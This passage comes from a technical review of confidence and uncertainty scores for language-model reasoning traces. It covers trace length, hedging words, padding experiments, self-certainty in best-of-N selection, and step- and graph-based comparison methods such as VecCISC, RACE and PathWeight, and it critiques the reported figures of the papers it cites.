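Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each method and tested it on their ten question sets. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO.

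The gain therefore does not require GRPO's length bias. But this gain is much smaller than the difference between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the large reasoning models, and more than two thirds of the improvement with Dr. GRPO comes from two question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Part of the large models' signal could still come from biased training. Skywork-OR1, for example, was trained with a corrected version of GRPO, but it started from R1-Distill, which had been trained on another model's traces.

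### Expressions of doubt

Devic and colleagues' preferred explanation is that long traces contain more "forking tokens", such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "Another", where the model's next-token distribution tends to have high entropy. For OpenThinker2, they counted occurrences of the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy. This count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for trace length in the same runs.

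A longer trace has more room for any common word, and the median correlation between the count and trace length was above 0.8, so this doesn't show that expressions of doubt cause the signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports a direct check on Qwen3-8B. Counting hedges such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.47 after subtracting the part of the count that length could predict, using the same kind of regression as Vashurin and colleagues. The number of hedges relative to length did somewhat better, at 0.61.

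So most of the information in the hedge count was about length, at least for that model and task. Results on other tasks vary. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used regressions that adjusted for trace length, the model and the individual problem. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than correct ones, but did not clearly differ in how often they repeated phrases. On a second task, wrong traces repeated more phrases, and the difference in hedges was too uncertain to interpret.

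Repetition can be a sign of trouble in some tasks, but a routine check is not. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a score that compares the hedging in a reasoning trace with its explicit self-checking, on the idea that a check can resolve an earlier doubt. The score would distinguish between two traces of equal length if the doubts were resolved in only one of them.

### Length without reasoning training

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also challenges the claim that reasoning training makes length informative. The study covers eight model settings and eight answers to every problem. Four settings use reasoning: two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on, and two Olmo-3 models. The other four are two Gemma-3 models and the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off.

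On MATH-500, the AUROC of output length averaged 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which the paper describes as not trained for reasoning. Qwen3 with reasoning switched off is weaker evidence that output length is informative without reasoning training, because the model was still trained to reason.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* attributes the disagreement with Devic and colleagues to question format. Across the eight settings, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Mathematics problems need solutions of very different lengths, while a model may answer most multiple-choice questions at similar length. Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC of any confidence score on multiple-choice questions, because a correct guess looks like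 a wrong one.

Format can't be the whole explanation, since Devic and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning training on the same questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 755 characters on average when it was right and 886 when it was wrong. For Skywork-OR1, the averages were 2,666 and 4,601. Reasoning training may make length informative on questions that a model would otherwise answer briefly, whereas solutions to mathematics problems already vary enough in length without it.

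The strength of the signal also depends on the question set. In all eight settings, the AUROC of length was lower on the other four sets than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. In most settings, no other confidence signal in the study dropped more. Part of the drop probably comes from format, because two of the four other sets are multiple-choice, though *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* presents it as a failure to carry over to new kinds of questions. On AMC, which is also one of the four, length reached 0.965, the highest value in the study.

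The direction of the relationship between trace length and performance can also change. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports slightly better results for longer traces with most models, though the correlations were below 0.2 and statistically significant for only two models. Claude Opus 4.5's score for accuracy and completeness (F1) rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest. A small improvement is plausible in this task because the model has to find many relationships in a text, and more work can lead to a more complete answer.

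### Adding length without adding information

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared outputs of similar length by averaging AUROC over ten length groups for each of three recent reasoning models on each of four question sets.

They also lengthened the trace themselves in an experiment. They asked Gemma 4, a Google model, 24 short factual questions such as "What color is snow?" and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning block. They then filled the block with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and put the same answer after it. At each length, they checked that the model would still have given this answer. This kept the question, the answer and its correctness fixed while the padding changed.

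The table shows the results of both tests. The AUROC values are averages over the three models.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC, all outputs | AUROC, similar lengths | Effect of padding on Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.686 | 0.524 | Set by the researchers |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 | Rises |
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.669 | 0.653 | Falls |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 | Falls |
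| Based on the first token's probability | 0.533 | 0.525 | Almost none |
| $A_{\text{cone}}$ | 0.710 | 0.669 | Small, then levels off |

TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and adds up the resulting uncertainty over all tokens. $A_{\text{cone}}$ measures how closely the model's internal state at one point, the marker that ends the reasoning, aligns with directions associated with words of doubt.

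Padding an answer with low-entropy tokens raises its summed entropy and lowers its average entropy. Suppose an answer has ten tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, and the padding before it is 990 numbers with an average entropy of 0.01 nats. The sum rises from 5 to 14.9, so the model looks three times as uncertain. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.015, which makes the model look far more certain. Braun and colleagues found that the averaged scores all moved towards the low value of the padding, while summed scores kept growing.

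Comparing outputs of similar length doesn't reveal this problem with averages. Padding greatly changes mean token entropy and hardly affects $A_{\text{cone}}$, yet in that test mean token entropy lost only 0.014 and $A_{\text{cone}}$ lost 0.041. On Gemma 4 alone, mean token entropy again lost less, 0.022 compared with 0.068.

Traces of different lengths also differ in other ways. If a score responds to difficulty, and harder problems produce longer traces, the score will lose accuracy when only traces of similar length are compared, even if it never uses length. $A_{\text{cone}}$ may have lost accuracy in this way. Two traces of equal length can also come from an easy problem with a long check and a hard problem without one, and an average over tokens can still confuse them. Padding avoids both problems because the researchers choose the length, so the length can't result from difficulty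 or doubt.

The experiment doesn't contradict the evidence that natural trace length predicts errors, because the researchers set the length here, while the models set it in Devic and colleagues' tests. Braun and colleagues also found the natural association in their own data, where the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the question set. They excluded outputs that ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so unfinished traces can't explain the difference.

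A score can also resist padding without being useful. The score based on the first token's probability hardly changed, but its AUROC was close to chance. Instead of using a single position, a measure can keep the whole sequence of token uncertainties. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that average entropy falls over both correct and incorrect traces, but that the two differ clearly in certain sections. The shape of the curve predicted correctness in mathematics and logic, and a sum or mean would partly hide that shape.

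Counting is an extreme kind of padding. It lowers the averages because it is predictable, whereas random words would have raised them. Real checks are less predictable than counting and may change the answer, so the size of the effect in ordinary traces remains unknown. The experiment covers only one model and 24 easy questions. It leaves out semantic entropy because sampling new answers would have broken the rule that the answer stays fixed. It also does not test finer division, which would require rewriting the same argument with different numbers of steps.

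## Fluent wording and the probability of a reasoning trace

Ordinary reasoning has stretches that are easy to predict, as does padding made of consecutive numbers. "The trip was 60 miles long" repeats information from the question, and after "45 − 20 =" the next number is almost certain to be 25. A trace may therefore have a high average probability because each step follows from the previous ones, or only because its wording is fluent and familiar.

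The difference matters most in best-of-N selection, where engineers sample N traces for one question and keep the answer from the trace with the highest score. Since the question is the same for every trace, a score that only tracks the question's difficulty can't help choose between them.

### Three averages over a trace

Researchers commonly score traces in three ways. Average log-likelihood is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and mean token entropy serves as a confidence score once its sign is reversed. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced the third score. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from one in which every token is equally likely. For a trace of $N$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

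$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{NV} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \ln\big(V\, p_i(j)\big),$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. The inner sum gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including the thousands that make no sense at that point. Self-certainty therefore depends heavily on how firmly the model rules out implausible tokens. A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to illustrate this.

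| Next-token probabilities | Log-probability of a top token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.70 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the model gives about the same probability to two tokens, which could be "25" and "40", and almost none to the other two. Self-certainty is therefore much higher than in the first row, even though one token is clearly the most likely there.

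Choosing the most self-certain of several answers nevertheless works better than taking the first. With eight samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kang and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.3% on GSM8K and from 49.1% to 54.6% on the harder MATH set. A simple majority vote did better still, at 89.4% and 58.6%. They also found that log-likelihood and entropy favoured longer responses, while self-certainty hardly varied with length.

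They suggest that an average over the trace can reveal mistakes because an early error lowers the model's confidence in later steps. They illustrate this with two solutions to the same quadratic equation. If early errors had this effect in general, self-certainty would respond to the logic connecting the steps.

Three other methods combine the token scores differently, but all still start from how predictable the text was. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that a few very confident tokens can hide many uncertain stretches in an average. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least probable tokens, since many of the others are generic, but using the log-likelihood of the whole trace instead gave nearly the same final rankings (a correlation of 0.983). *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) keeps the full sequence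 of token confidences.

### Disrupting the steps

In January 2026 two researchers tested whether these scores depend on the logic between steps. They sampled ten traces per question from Qwen3-8B, a Llama model and a Phi model, using mathematics problems (MATH-500 and GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic questions (LogiQA and AR-LSAT). They disrupted the traces or the scoring and checked whether the highest-scoring trace was still as likely to have the right answer.

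One disruption was masking, where the researchers scored each step without the earlier ones, either alone or with the question. They also used a much smaller model to compute the scores, and shuffled the sentences. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 only, they paraphrased the sentences or cut off the end of the trace.

Masking lowered Qwen3-8B's average selection accuracy from 51.77% to 49.98%. The averages for two of the other disruptions changed even less:

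| Scoring | Qwen3-8B | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 48.66% | 29.05% | 31.88% |
| Original traces, smaller scoring model | 47.99% | 29.31% | 31.59% |
| Shuffled sentences | 48.40% | 29.01% | 32.96% |

Paraphrasing cost 0.2 points with self-certainty and log-likelihood, and nothing with entropy. The researchers conclude that the scores mainly capture fluency and familiar patterns.

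Paraphrasing a trace should not change its score, so that result would be desirable, but a score that did not depend on the order of the argument would be defective. Selection accuracy measures both properties only indirectly, because it can stay the same when the scores change. Paraphrasing could change every score a great deal and leave the same trace ranked first, or it could put a different trace with the same answer first.

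Masking doesn't remove all the logic, either. The last step of output C in the bike-trip problem is "45 − 20 = 25". A model given only this step can't determine where 45 came from, but it can still recognise correct subtraction. Masking should matter more for output F, where "60 − 20 = 40" is correct arithmetic and the mistake is leaving out the last 15 miles.

The evidence from truncation is weaker than it looks. The researchers report good selection accuracy from the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which they call a short prefix. But they give the average trace length as 22,000 characters, or only 5,500 tokens at about four characters per token, so truncating at that limit would leave a typical trace almost whole.

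### What selection accuracy can reveal

Selection accuracy can change only on questions where some of the ten traces are right and others wrong. Suppose all ten are right on 94% of questions, all ten are wrong on 2%, and five are right on the remaining 4%. Choosing at random then gives 96% accuracy, and always choosing a right trace when there is one gives 98%. Even a disruption that made a perfect confidence score no better than random would therefore lower accuracy by only two points.

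To account for this, one can compute the share of the possible gain that a score achieves,

$$\frac{s - r}{b - r},$$

where $s$ is its selection accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of random choice and $b$ is the share of questions with at least one correct trace. If $s$ is close to $r$ before the disruption, the score has no advantage to lose.

Selecting Qwen3-8B's answers by self-certainty probably worked little better than picking one at random. The researchers' appendix reports that this selection was 97.6% accurate on MATH-500 and 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 97.4% and 62.0% for the same model in reasoning mode, though sampling settings may differ. The paraphrase test used only this model and MATH-500, where 0.2 points is one question out of 500, so it can't establish that wording doesn't affect the scores.

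Other figures in the main results seem to reflect errors in extracting or grading answers. Qwen3-8B gets 94.1% on the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 36.1% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. On AR-LSAT it gets 21.7%, about the level of guessing among five options. The appendix reports 96.5% on GSM8K and 85.7% on AR-LSAT for the same model when self-certainty is used to select from the original traces. The Llama model gets 26.9% on GSM8K in the main results and 89.5% in the appendix, and the second figure is much closer to what Kang and colleagues found.

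The appendix figures are more plausible, and they change the result for shuffling. The table gives the accuracy of selection by self-certainty before and after the researchers shuffled the sentences.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6% → 98.2% | 52.2% → 46.2% | 46.6% → 42.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.5% → 96.4% | 89.5% → 85.5% | 84.8% → 81.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.1% → 62.1% | 24.8% → 25.3% | 29.3% → 26.8% |
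| LogiQA | 76.3% → 75.4% | 42.9% → 42.1% | 38.7% → 39.2% |
| AR-LSAT | 85.7% → 83.5% | 26.1% → 24.8% | 26.5% → 29.1% |

Shuffling hardly affects Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where there is little room for change. It lowers accuracy for Llama and Phi on both mathematics sets, and the pattern is the same for log-likelihood and entropy, with drops of 1.2 to 6.4 points. Llama's drop on GSM8K is 52 of 1,319 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

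These drops are large compared with the usual gains from selection. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, selecting by self-certainty scored 5.2 points higher than taking the first answer on GSM8K and 5.6 points higher on MATH. Shuffling lowered the Llama model's score by 3.9 points on GSM8K and 6.0 on MATH-500. The two experiments used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that shuffling can remove most of the benefit of selection on mathematics.

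The appendix undercuts the claim that order is nearly irrelevant, but leaves open why order matters. It doesn't prove that the scores depend on the logic, because shuffling disrupts the ordinary flow of the text along with the argument. For example, a sentence that begins with "So" is harder to predict at the start of a trace than after a calculation, whether or not the calculation supports it.

Corrupting one step is a cleaner test because it can leave the rest of the trace in place. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this and measures the proportional loss in the model's confidence in the correct answer. A value near zero means the answer hardly depends on that step, and a negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer. However, this tests the probability of the answer rather than the average over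 the trace.

### Subtracting fluency

The two researchers also propose a score meant to isolate the connections between steps. If $R(y)$ is the ordinary score of a trace $y$ and $\hat R(y)$ is its score under masking, their contrastive metric is

$$R_{\text{causal}}(y) = R(y) - \alpha \hat R(y),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main results. Smooth wording should raise both terms, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of its effect. With log-likelihood and $\alpha = 1$, the difference is the average amount by which the earlier steps make each token easier to predict.

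Earlier steps also make repetition easy to predict. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.3 when the earlier steps are masked. When those steps are visible, the probability rises to 0.5 for the token that continues a valid new inference and to 0.99 for the token that repeats earlier text. The log-probability rises by 0.51 for the new inference and by 1.19 for the repetition, so the metric would score the repetition higher.

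The results give no good evidence that the contrastive metric selects better answers. In the main results, which used self-certainty for $R$, it raised average selection accuracy from 38.72% to 39.11%, but these averages include the implausible figures for GSM8K and AR-LSAT. Accuracy fell slightly on those two datasets and rose by 1.54 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.90 on LogiQA. In the appendix, the metric with $\alpha = 0.5$ does worse than plain self-certainty for all three models: 83.0% against 83.4% for Qwen3-8B, 45.9% against 47.1% for Llama, and 44.8% against 45.2% for Phi.

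Its greater sensitivity to disruption has more support, although the researchers misdescribe their own numbers. They report that shuffling lowers the metric's accuracy by 0.17 points and that the smaller scoring model lowers it by 1.44. Those figures are actually the gaps between the contrastive metric and self-certainty after each disruption. The table's averages give these drops instead:

| Disruption | Self-certainty | Contrastive metric |
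|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 0.47 points | 1.02 points |
| Smaller scoring model | 2.19 points | 4.02 points |

GPQA-Diamond accounts for nearly half of the 4.02 points. Using a smaller scoring model also leaves every step in place, so a drop on that benchmark may only mean that the smaller model is worse at judging science questions.

### Repeating the answer

Some methods use the trace only as context and score the probability of the final answer that follows it. The wording of the trace can greatly affect this score. Output F ends with "So Henry rode 60 − 20 = 40 miles", so the model will almost certainly write "40" as its final answer, because the trace has just stated it.

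In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared answers with and without a reasoning trace and used the same rejection score as Vashurin and colleagues. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the rejection score for the answer's sequence probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. In a version of the model trained to reason, accuracy was 80.3% and the rejection score was 0.01.

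Longer traces had lower confidence, so trace length doesn't explain the inflated confidence. But the more often the predicted answer appeared in a trace, the higher its probability, even when it was wrong. This may be because a model that already gives an answer high probability mentions it more often. To test whether the mentions themselves affect the probability, Welch and colleagues replaced each one with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. For comparison, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

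The table shows rejection scores for sequence probability, using only questions where the trace contained the predicted answer. OK-VQA questions are open-ended and require outside knowledge.

| Context before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

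Masking the mentions recovered 94% of the loss caused by the trace on OK-VQA, but only 21% on MathVista. A calculation can lead to a single result without stating it, so the model may still favor that result after the mentions are masked. Masking random tokens made the MathVista score worse, probably because it damaged the calculation.

In another test on 200 MathVista questions, Welch and colleagues asked the model to reason and answer again in the same conversation. After one round, the probability of the repeated answer rose almost to 1, and by then it mostly measured how well the answer matched the earlier text.

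Agreement among samples held up better, because separate traces can lead to different answers. On MathVista, its rejection score rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it, and to 0.77 in the model trained to reason. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust, but in their own results on photographs of cat and dog breeds, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a trace first.

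## Comparing reasoning traces by steps and structure

Voting over final answers, as in self-consistency, ignores the earlier steps of each trace. Those steps could show where a trace went wrong, or that a correct answer rests on a mistake. To use them, a program has to distinguish differences in reasoning from differences in the order, number or wording of the steps.

### Two correct traces and a near copy

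Maya buys four pencils at 2 dollars each and three notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? The table shows three traces a model might write.

| Trace | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pencils cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars. The notebooks cost 3 × 5 = 15 dollars. Together they cost 8 + 15 = 23 dollars. The change is 50 − 23 = 27 dollars. |
| 2 | The notebooks cost 3 × 5 = 15 dollars. The pencils cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars. The change is 50 − 15 − 8 = 27 dollars. |
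| 3 | The pencils cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars. The notebooks cost 3 + 5 = 8 dollars. Together they cost 8 + 8 = 16 dollars. The change is 50 − 16 = 34 dollars. |

Trace 2 starts with the notebooks and leaves out the total, so it has three steps instead of four. Trace 3 is the same as trace 1 except that it adds 3 and 5 instead of multiplying them, and the wrong cost carries through to the end.

If we count numbers and signs as words, the Rouge-L similarity is 0.83 between traces 1 and 3 but only 0.62 between traces 1 and 2. A program that grouped traces by word overlap would therefore wrongly pair trace 1 with trace 3 instead of trace 2. Paraphrase doesn't cause this error, since all three traces use the same sentence templates.

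Stock phrases raise the similarity between every pair of traces. Suppose each trace began with the same 20 words: "Let's think step by step. First, we need to find out what Maya bought and how much it all cost." The similarity between traces 2 and 3, which disagree about the answer, would rise from 0.52 to 0.70, although the new words contain no reasoning.

Embeddings have a similar problem even after stock phrases are removed. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models factual questions along with a document containing a wrong answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under another. Before comparing the traces, he removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Traces with opposite conclusions had an average cosine similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for traces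 that reached the same conclusion and 0.140 for traces about different questions.

In one pair of traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. It went along with the document's claim that he was a politician in one trace and rejected it in the other. The cosine similarity was 0.916, which reflects how much the two texts overlap but doesn't show that they disagree about the claim. GPT-4o was an exception. Its traces differed clearly more when its answer changed, though this result rests on only 12 pairs.

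Comparing final answers avoids the problem. Traces 1 and 2 both give 27 and trace 3 gives 34, so self-consistency assigns 27 a confidence of 2/3. But it would assign the same confidence even if trace 2 had reached 27 through two mistakes that cancelled out.

### Removing near-duplicates before a vote

One way to use the traces without trusting similarity too far is to keep the vote on final answers and compare traces only within each answer. This can make a weighted vote cheaper. In confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), a language model called the critic reads every trace and rates from 0 to 1 how likely its answer is to be right, and these ratings determine how much each vote counts. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, reduce the number of traces the critic has to read:

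1. Sample 20 traces and compute an embedding of each.
2. Group the traces by final answer.
3. Within each group, sort the embeddings into at most $K$ clusters, and keep the trace closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Have the critic rate the remaining traces, turn the ratings into weights, and choose the answer with the largest total weight.

With $c_i$ for the critic's rating and $T$ for a setting that controls how much differences between ratings matter, the weight of trace $i$ is

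$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}.$$

The sum must cover the remaining traces for all answers. As printed in the paper, it covers only the traces for one answer, which would give every answer a total weight of 1 and tie the vote.

Step 2 separates traces by answer, so trace 3 can't be in the same cluster as trace 1, however similar they look. Among traces with the same answer, layout can still determine the clusters. Petullo and colleagues show how their method sorted GPT-4o mini's traces for a question about which sport features in the film *Kingpin*. Five traces in one cluster state that the film is about bowling and pick that option. Traces in another cluster state the same fact, then go through the ten options one by one. The reasoning is the same, so the critic processes an unnecessary trace.

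Clustering also changes the balance of the vote. If 15 traces give one answer and 5 give another, setting $K$ to 5 can leave each answer with 5 votes, so that only the critic's ratings separate them. Petullo and colleagues used 20% of the questions to choose $K$ and $T$ separately for each model and question set, which should exclude settings that make the results much worse.

The tests covered five models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Hierarchical clustering, which starts with single traces and repeatedly merges the closest clusters, reduced critic calls by 30%. Its average accuracy equalled CISC's or exceeded it by at most 0.7 points. CISC beat an unweighted vote by no more than 1.6 points, so there was little accuracy to lose. A second clustering algorithm, k-means, reduced critic calls by 35%, but its accuracy was slightly less consistent.

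The paper also reports a 47% saving in tokens over the whole process, but its other figures imply about 28%. The critic uses 77% of all tokens, and k-means cuts the critic's token use by 36%. The sampling stage uses as many tokens as before, so the total can't fall by more than 36%.

As a control, Petullo and colleagues picked traces at random within each answer instead of clustering them. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 54.7% with random selection and 77.4% with clustering. With the same $K$, both versions keep the same number of traces for every answer, so they can differ only in the ratings those traces receive. That makes a gap of more than 20 points hard to explain by clustering alone, and suggests that something else differed too.

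### Key steps and contradictions

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called RACE, which discards the parts of each trace that aren't needed for the answer and then checks whether two traces agree on a particular step. VecCISC doesn't check for agreement on individual steps.

The model writes one main output with greedy decoding and five more with sampling. A second model, the extractor, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and writes a short list of the steps that lead to the answer. To train the extractor, the researchers had a larger model summarise traces in several ways. They kept the summaries that still let the larger model reach the correct answer, chose the shortest, and used an entailment model to discard any that didn't fit the original trace.

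An entailment model then compares each key step of the main output with the key steps of every sample. If $\delta(s_j, C_i)$ is the probability that step $s_j$ contradicts the list $C_i$, the score for $N$ samples is

$$S_{CC} = \sum_j w_j \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta(s_j, C_i)\right).$$

A higher value means more uncertainty. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and reflect how much the extractor attends to each step when it processes the answer.

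If trace 3 is the main output, its claim that the notebooks cost 8 dollars contradicts both other traces. If trace 1 is the main output, its total of 23 doesn't contradict trace 2, because trace 2 gives no total. Extra steps and a different order therefore don't count as contradictions, provided the entailment model makes no mistakes.

RACE adds three more scores, all with equal weight. The first is a version of semantic entropy that also accounts for how similar the answers within each class are. The second is the extractor's uncertainty about the sampled answers, given the main output's key steps. The third is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the key steps, used as a sign of speculation.

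The table shows AUROC on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The raw-trace column applies the same contradiction check to the full text, split at blank lines. "Answers only" uses only RACE's version of semantic entropy.

| Reasoning model | Raw traces | Answers only | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.612 | 0.745 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.585 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
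| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.656 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.779 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.663 | 0.782 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.539 | 0.754 | 0.767 |

Comparing raw traces did much worse than ignoring them. Adding the raw comparison to the answer score could lower AUROC, which fell from 0.816 to 0.724 for DeepSeek-R1 on TriviaQA. When the researchers compared key steps instead, that comparison alone reached an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.798 on HotpotQA for the five models they tested this way.

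The extractor makes traces easier to compare, but this may be partly because its lists of steps reveal the answer. It reads the answer before it selects the steps, so its lists probably state or imply that answer, and two lists with different answers will then contradict each other. This would explain why comparing key steps alone works about as well as comparing answers alone. The key steps must still add some information, since removing the key-step score from RACE lowered performance by 0.020 to 0.033. Weighting the steps by attention improved performance by less than 0.006.

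RACE did best in nearly all tests with reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. An exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 0.774 and ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.803. The researchers limited main outputs to 2,048 tokens and excluded those in which the model was still reasoning at the limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about the very long traces where removing unneeded steps should matter most.

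### Resampling one step at a time

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* proposes another way to avoid matching steps across traces, called prefix-conditioned sampling. It holds the earlier text fixed and continues every new sample from the same point, so a program doesn't have to work out which steps correspond.

For a trace with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the method gives the model the original prompt and the steps before $s_i$, and draws ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A language model judges whether each continuation is consistent with $s_i$, and the share judged consistent is the confidence in that step. Repeating this for every step of a long trace would take too much computation, so the method covers at most 20 steps, including the first and last, with the others spread evenly between them. That can still require 40,000 new tokens and 200 judgments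 for one trace.

For trace 3, the method would keep "The pencils cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars" and let the model continue. If nine of ten continuations multiply 3 by 5, the wrong step gets a confidence of 0.1. The next two steps could still get 1.0, because continuations that start from notebooks costing 8 dollars should reach a total of 16 and change of 34. The low score shows where the trace went wrong. Averaging the four steps, with 1.0 for the pencils, gives 0.78, which hides the error again.

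The order of steps can still affect the confidence score. Given only the question, a model may start with the pencils half the time and with the notebooks the other half. Either order is fine, but a judge who checks whether the next step is the same would give trace 1's opening a confidence of 0.5, while one who checks only for conflicts would give it 1.0.

The paper uses these scores to study whether a model's wording matches its confidence, not to predict correct answers. Its averages suggest that stable steps are a poor guide to accuracy across question sets. On competition mathematics (AIME), QwQ-32B got 87% right with an average step confidence of 0.79. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it got 11% right, but its average step confidence was still 0.70. The score could still rank traces by how likely they are to be correct within a single set.

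The resampling score seems to depend less on assertive wording than token probabilities do. The researchers had a language model rate how decisive each trace sounded. Across traces, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a confidence score based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with the resampling score. Random error from using ten continuations per step would also lower the second correlation, so not all of the difference is evidence that the resampling score is less sensitive to style.

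### Paths that converge on an answer

The methods described so far treat a trace as one text or as a list of steps. A graph can also record which steps follow which, and where traces meet. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) build such a graph from ten sampled traces, based on the idea that an answer is more likely to be right if many different lines of reasoning lead to it.

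They prompt the model to divide its reasoning into the smallest possible steps. Each step becomes a node with an arrow to the next step in the same trace, and traces with the same answer end in the same answer node. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then looks for equivalent steps in different traces. Steps count as equivalent only if they contain the same reasoning, with nothing additional or conflicting.

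The researchers compute confidence in three ways:

- **CenConf** uses Katz centrality, which rates a node by how many others lead to it and reduces the influence of those further away. At the default setting, each additional step reduces a node's influence by a factor of ten, so the direct votes for an answer matter most.
- **PathConv** counts the routes from the question to each answer and divides by the total for all answers. Links between equivalent steps let a route cross from one trace to another.
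- **PathWeight** merges equivalent steps into one node $v$ with a weight $w(v)$ equal to the number of original steps in it. The score of a path is the product of its weights, and the confidence in answer $A$ is the share of the total score that belongs to paths ending there:

$$\text{Conf}(A) = \frac{\sum_{\pi \to A} \prod_{v \in \pi} w(v)}{\sum_{A'} \sum_{\pi \to A'} \prod_{v \in \pi} w(v)}.$$

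All three traces about Maya include the pencil cost, and traces 1 and 2 also share the notebook cost. If every match becomes a merged node, trace 1 adds an arrow from pencils to notebooks and trace 2 adds one from notebooks to pencils, which makes a loop. Zhang and colleagues found loops in fewer than 5% of their graphs, attributed most of them to mistakes by the matching model, and removed them by discarding some of the matches. Here, though, every match is correct, and the loop arises because traces 1 and 2 calculate the two costs in different but valid orders.

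Suppose the program keeps trace 2's pencil step separate to break the loop. Four paths then lead to 27, with scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2, and one path leads to 34, with a score of 2. The confidence in 27 is $12/14 = 0.86$, compared with 0.67 for a plain vote. But some of these paths aren't sound reasoning. One goes from the question to the notebook cost and then to the total of 23 without working out the price of the pencils.

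PathWeight also makes confidence depend on step count again. Suppose four traces split evenly between two answers, and the two traces for each answer share every step. Each trace has three steps for one answer and six for the other. The path scores are $2^3 = 8$ and $2^6 = 64$, so the answer with shorter traces gets a confidence of 0.11, although half of the votes support it. Asking for the smallest possible steps should make traces more uniform, but it can't ensure that different approaches have the same number of steps.

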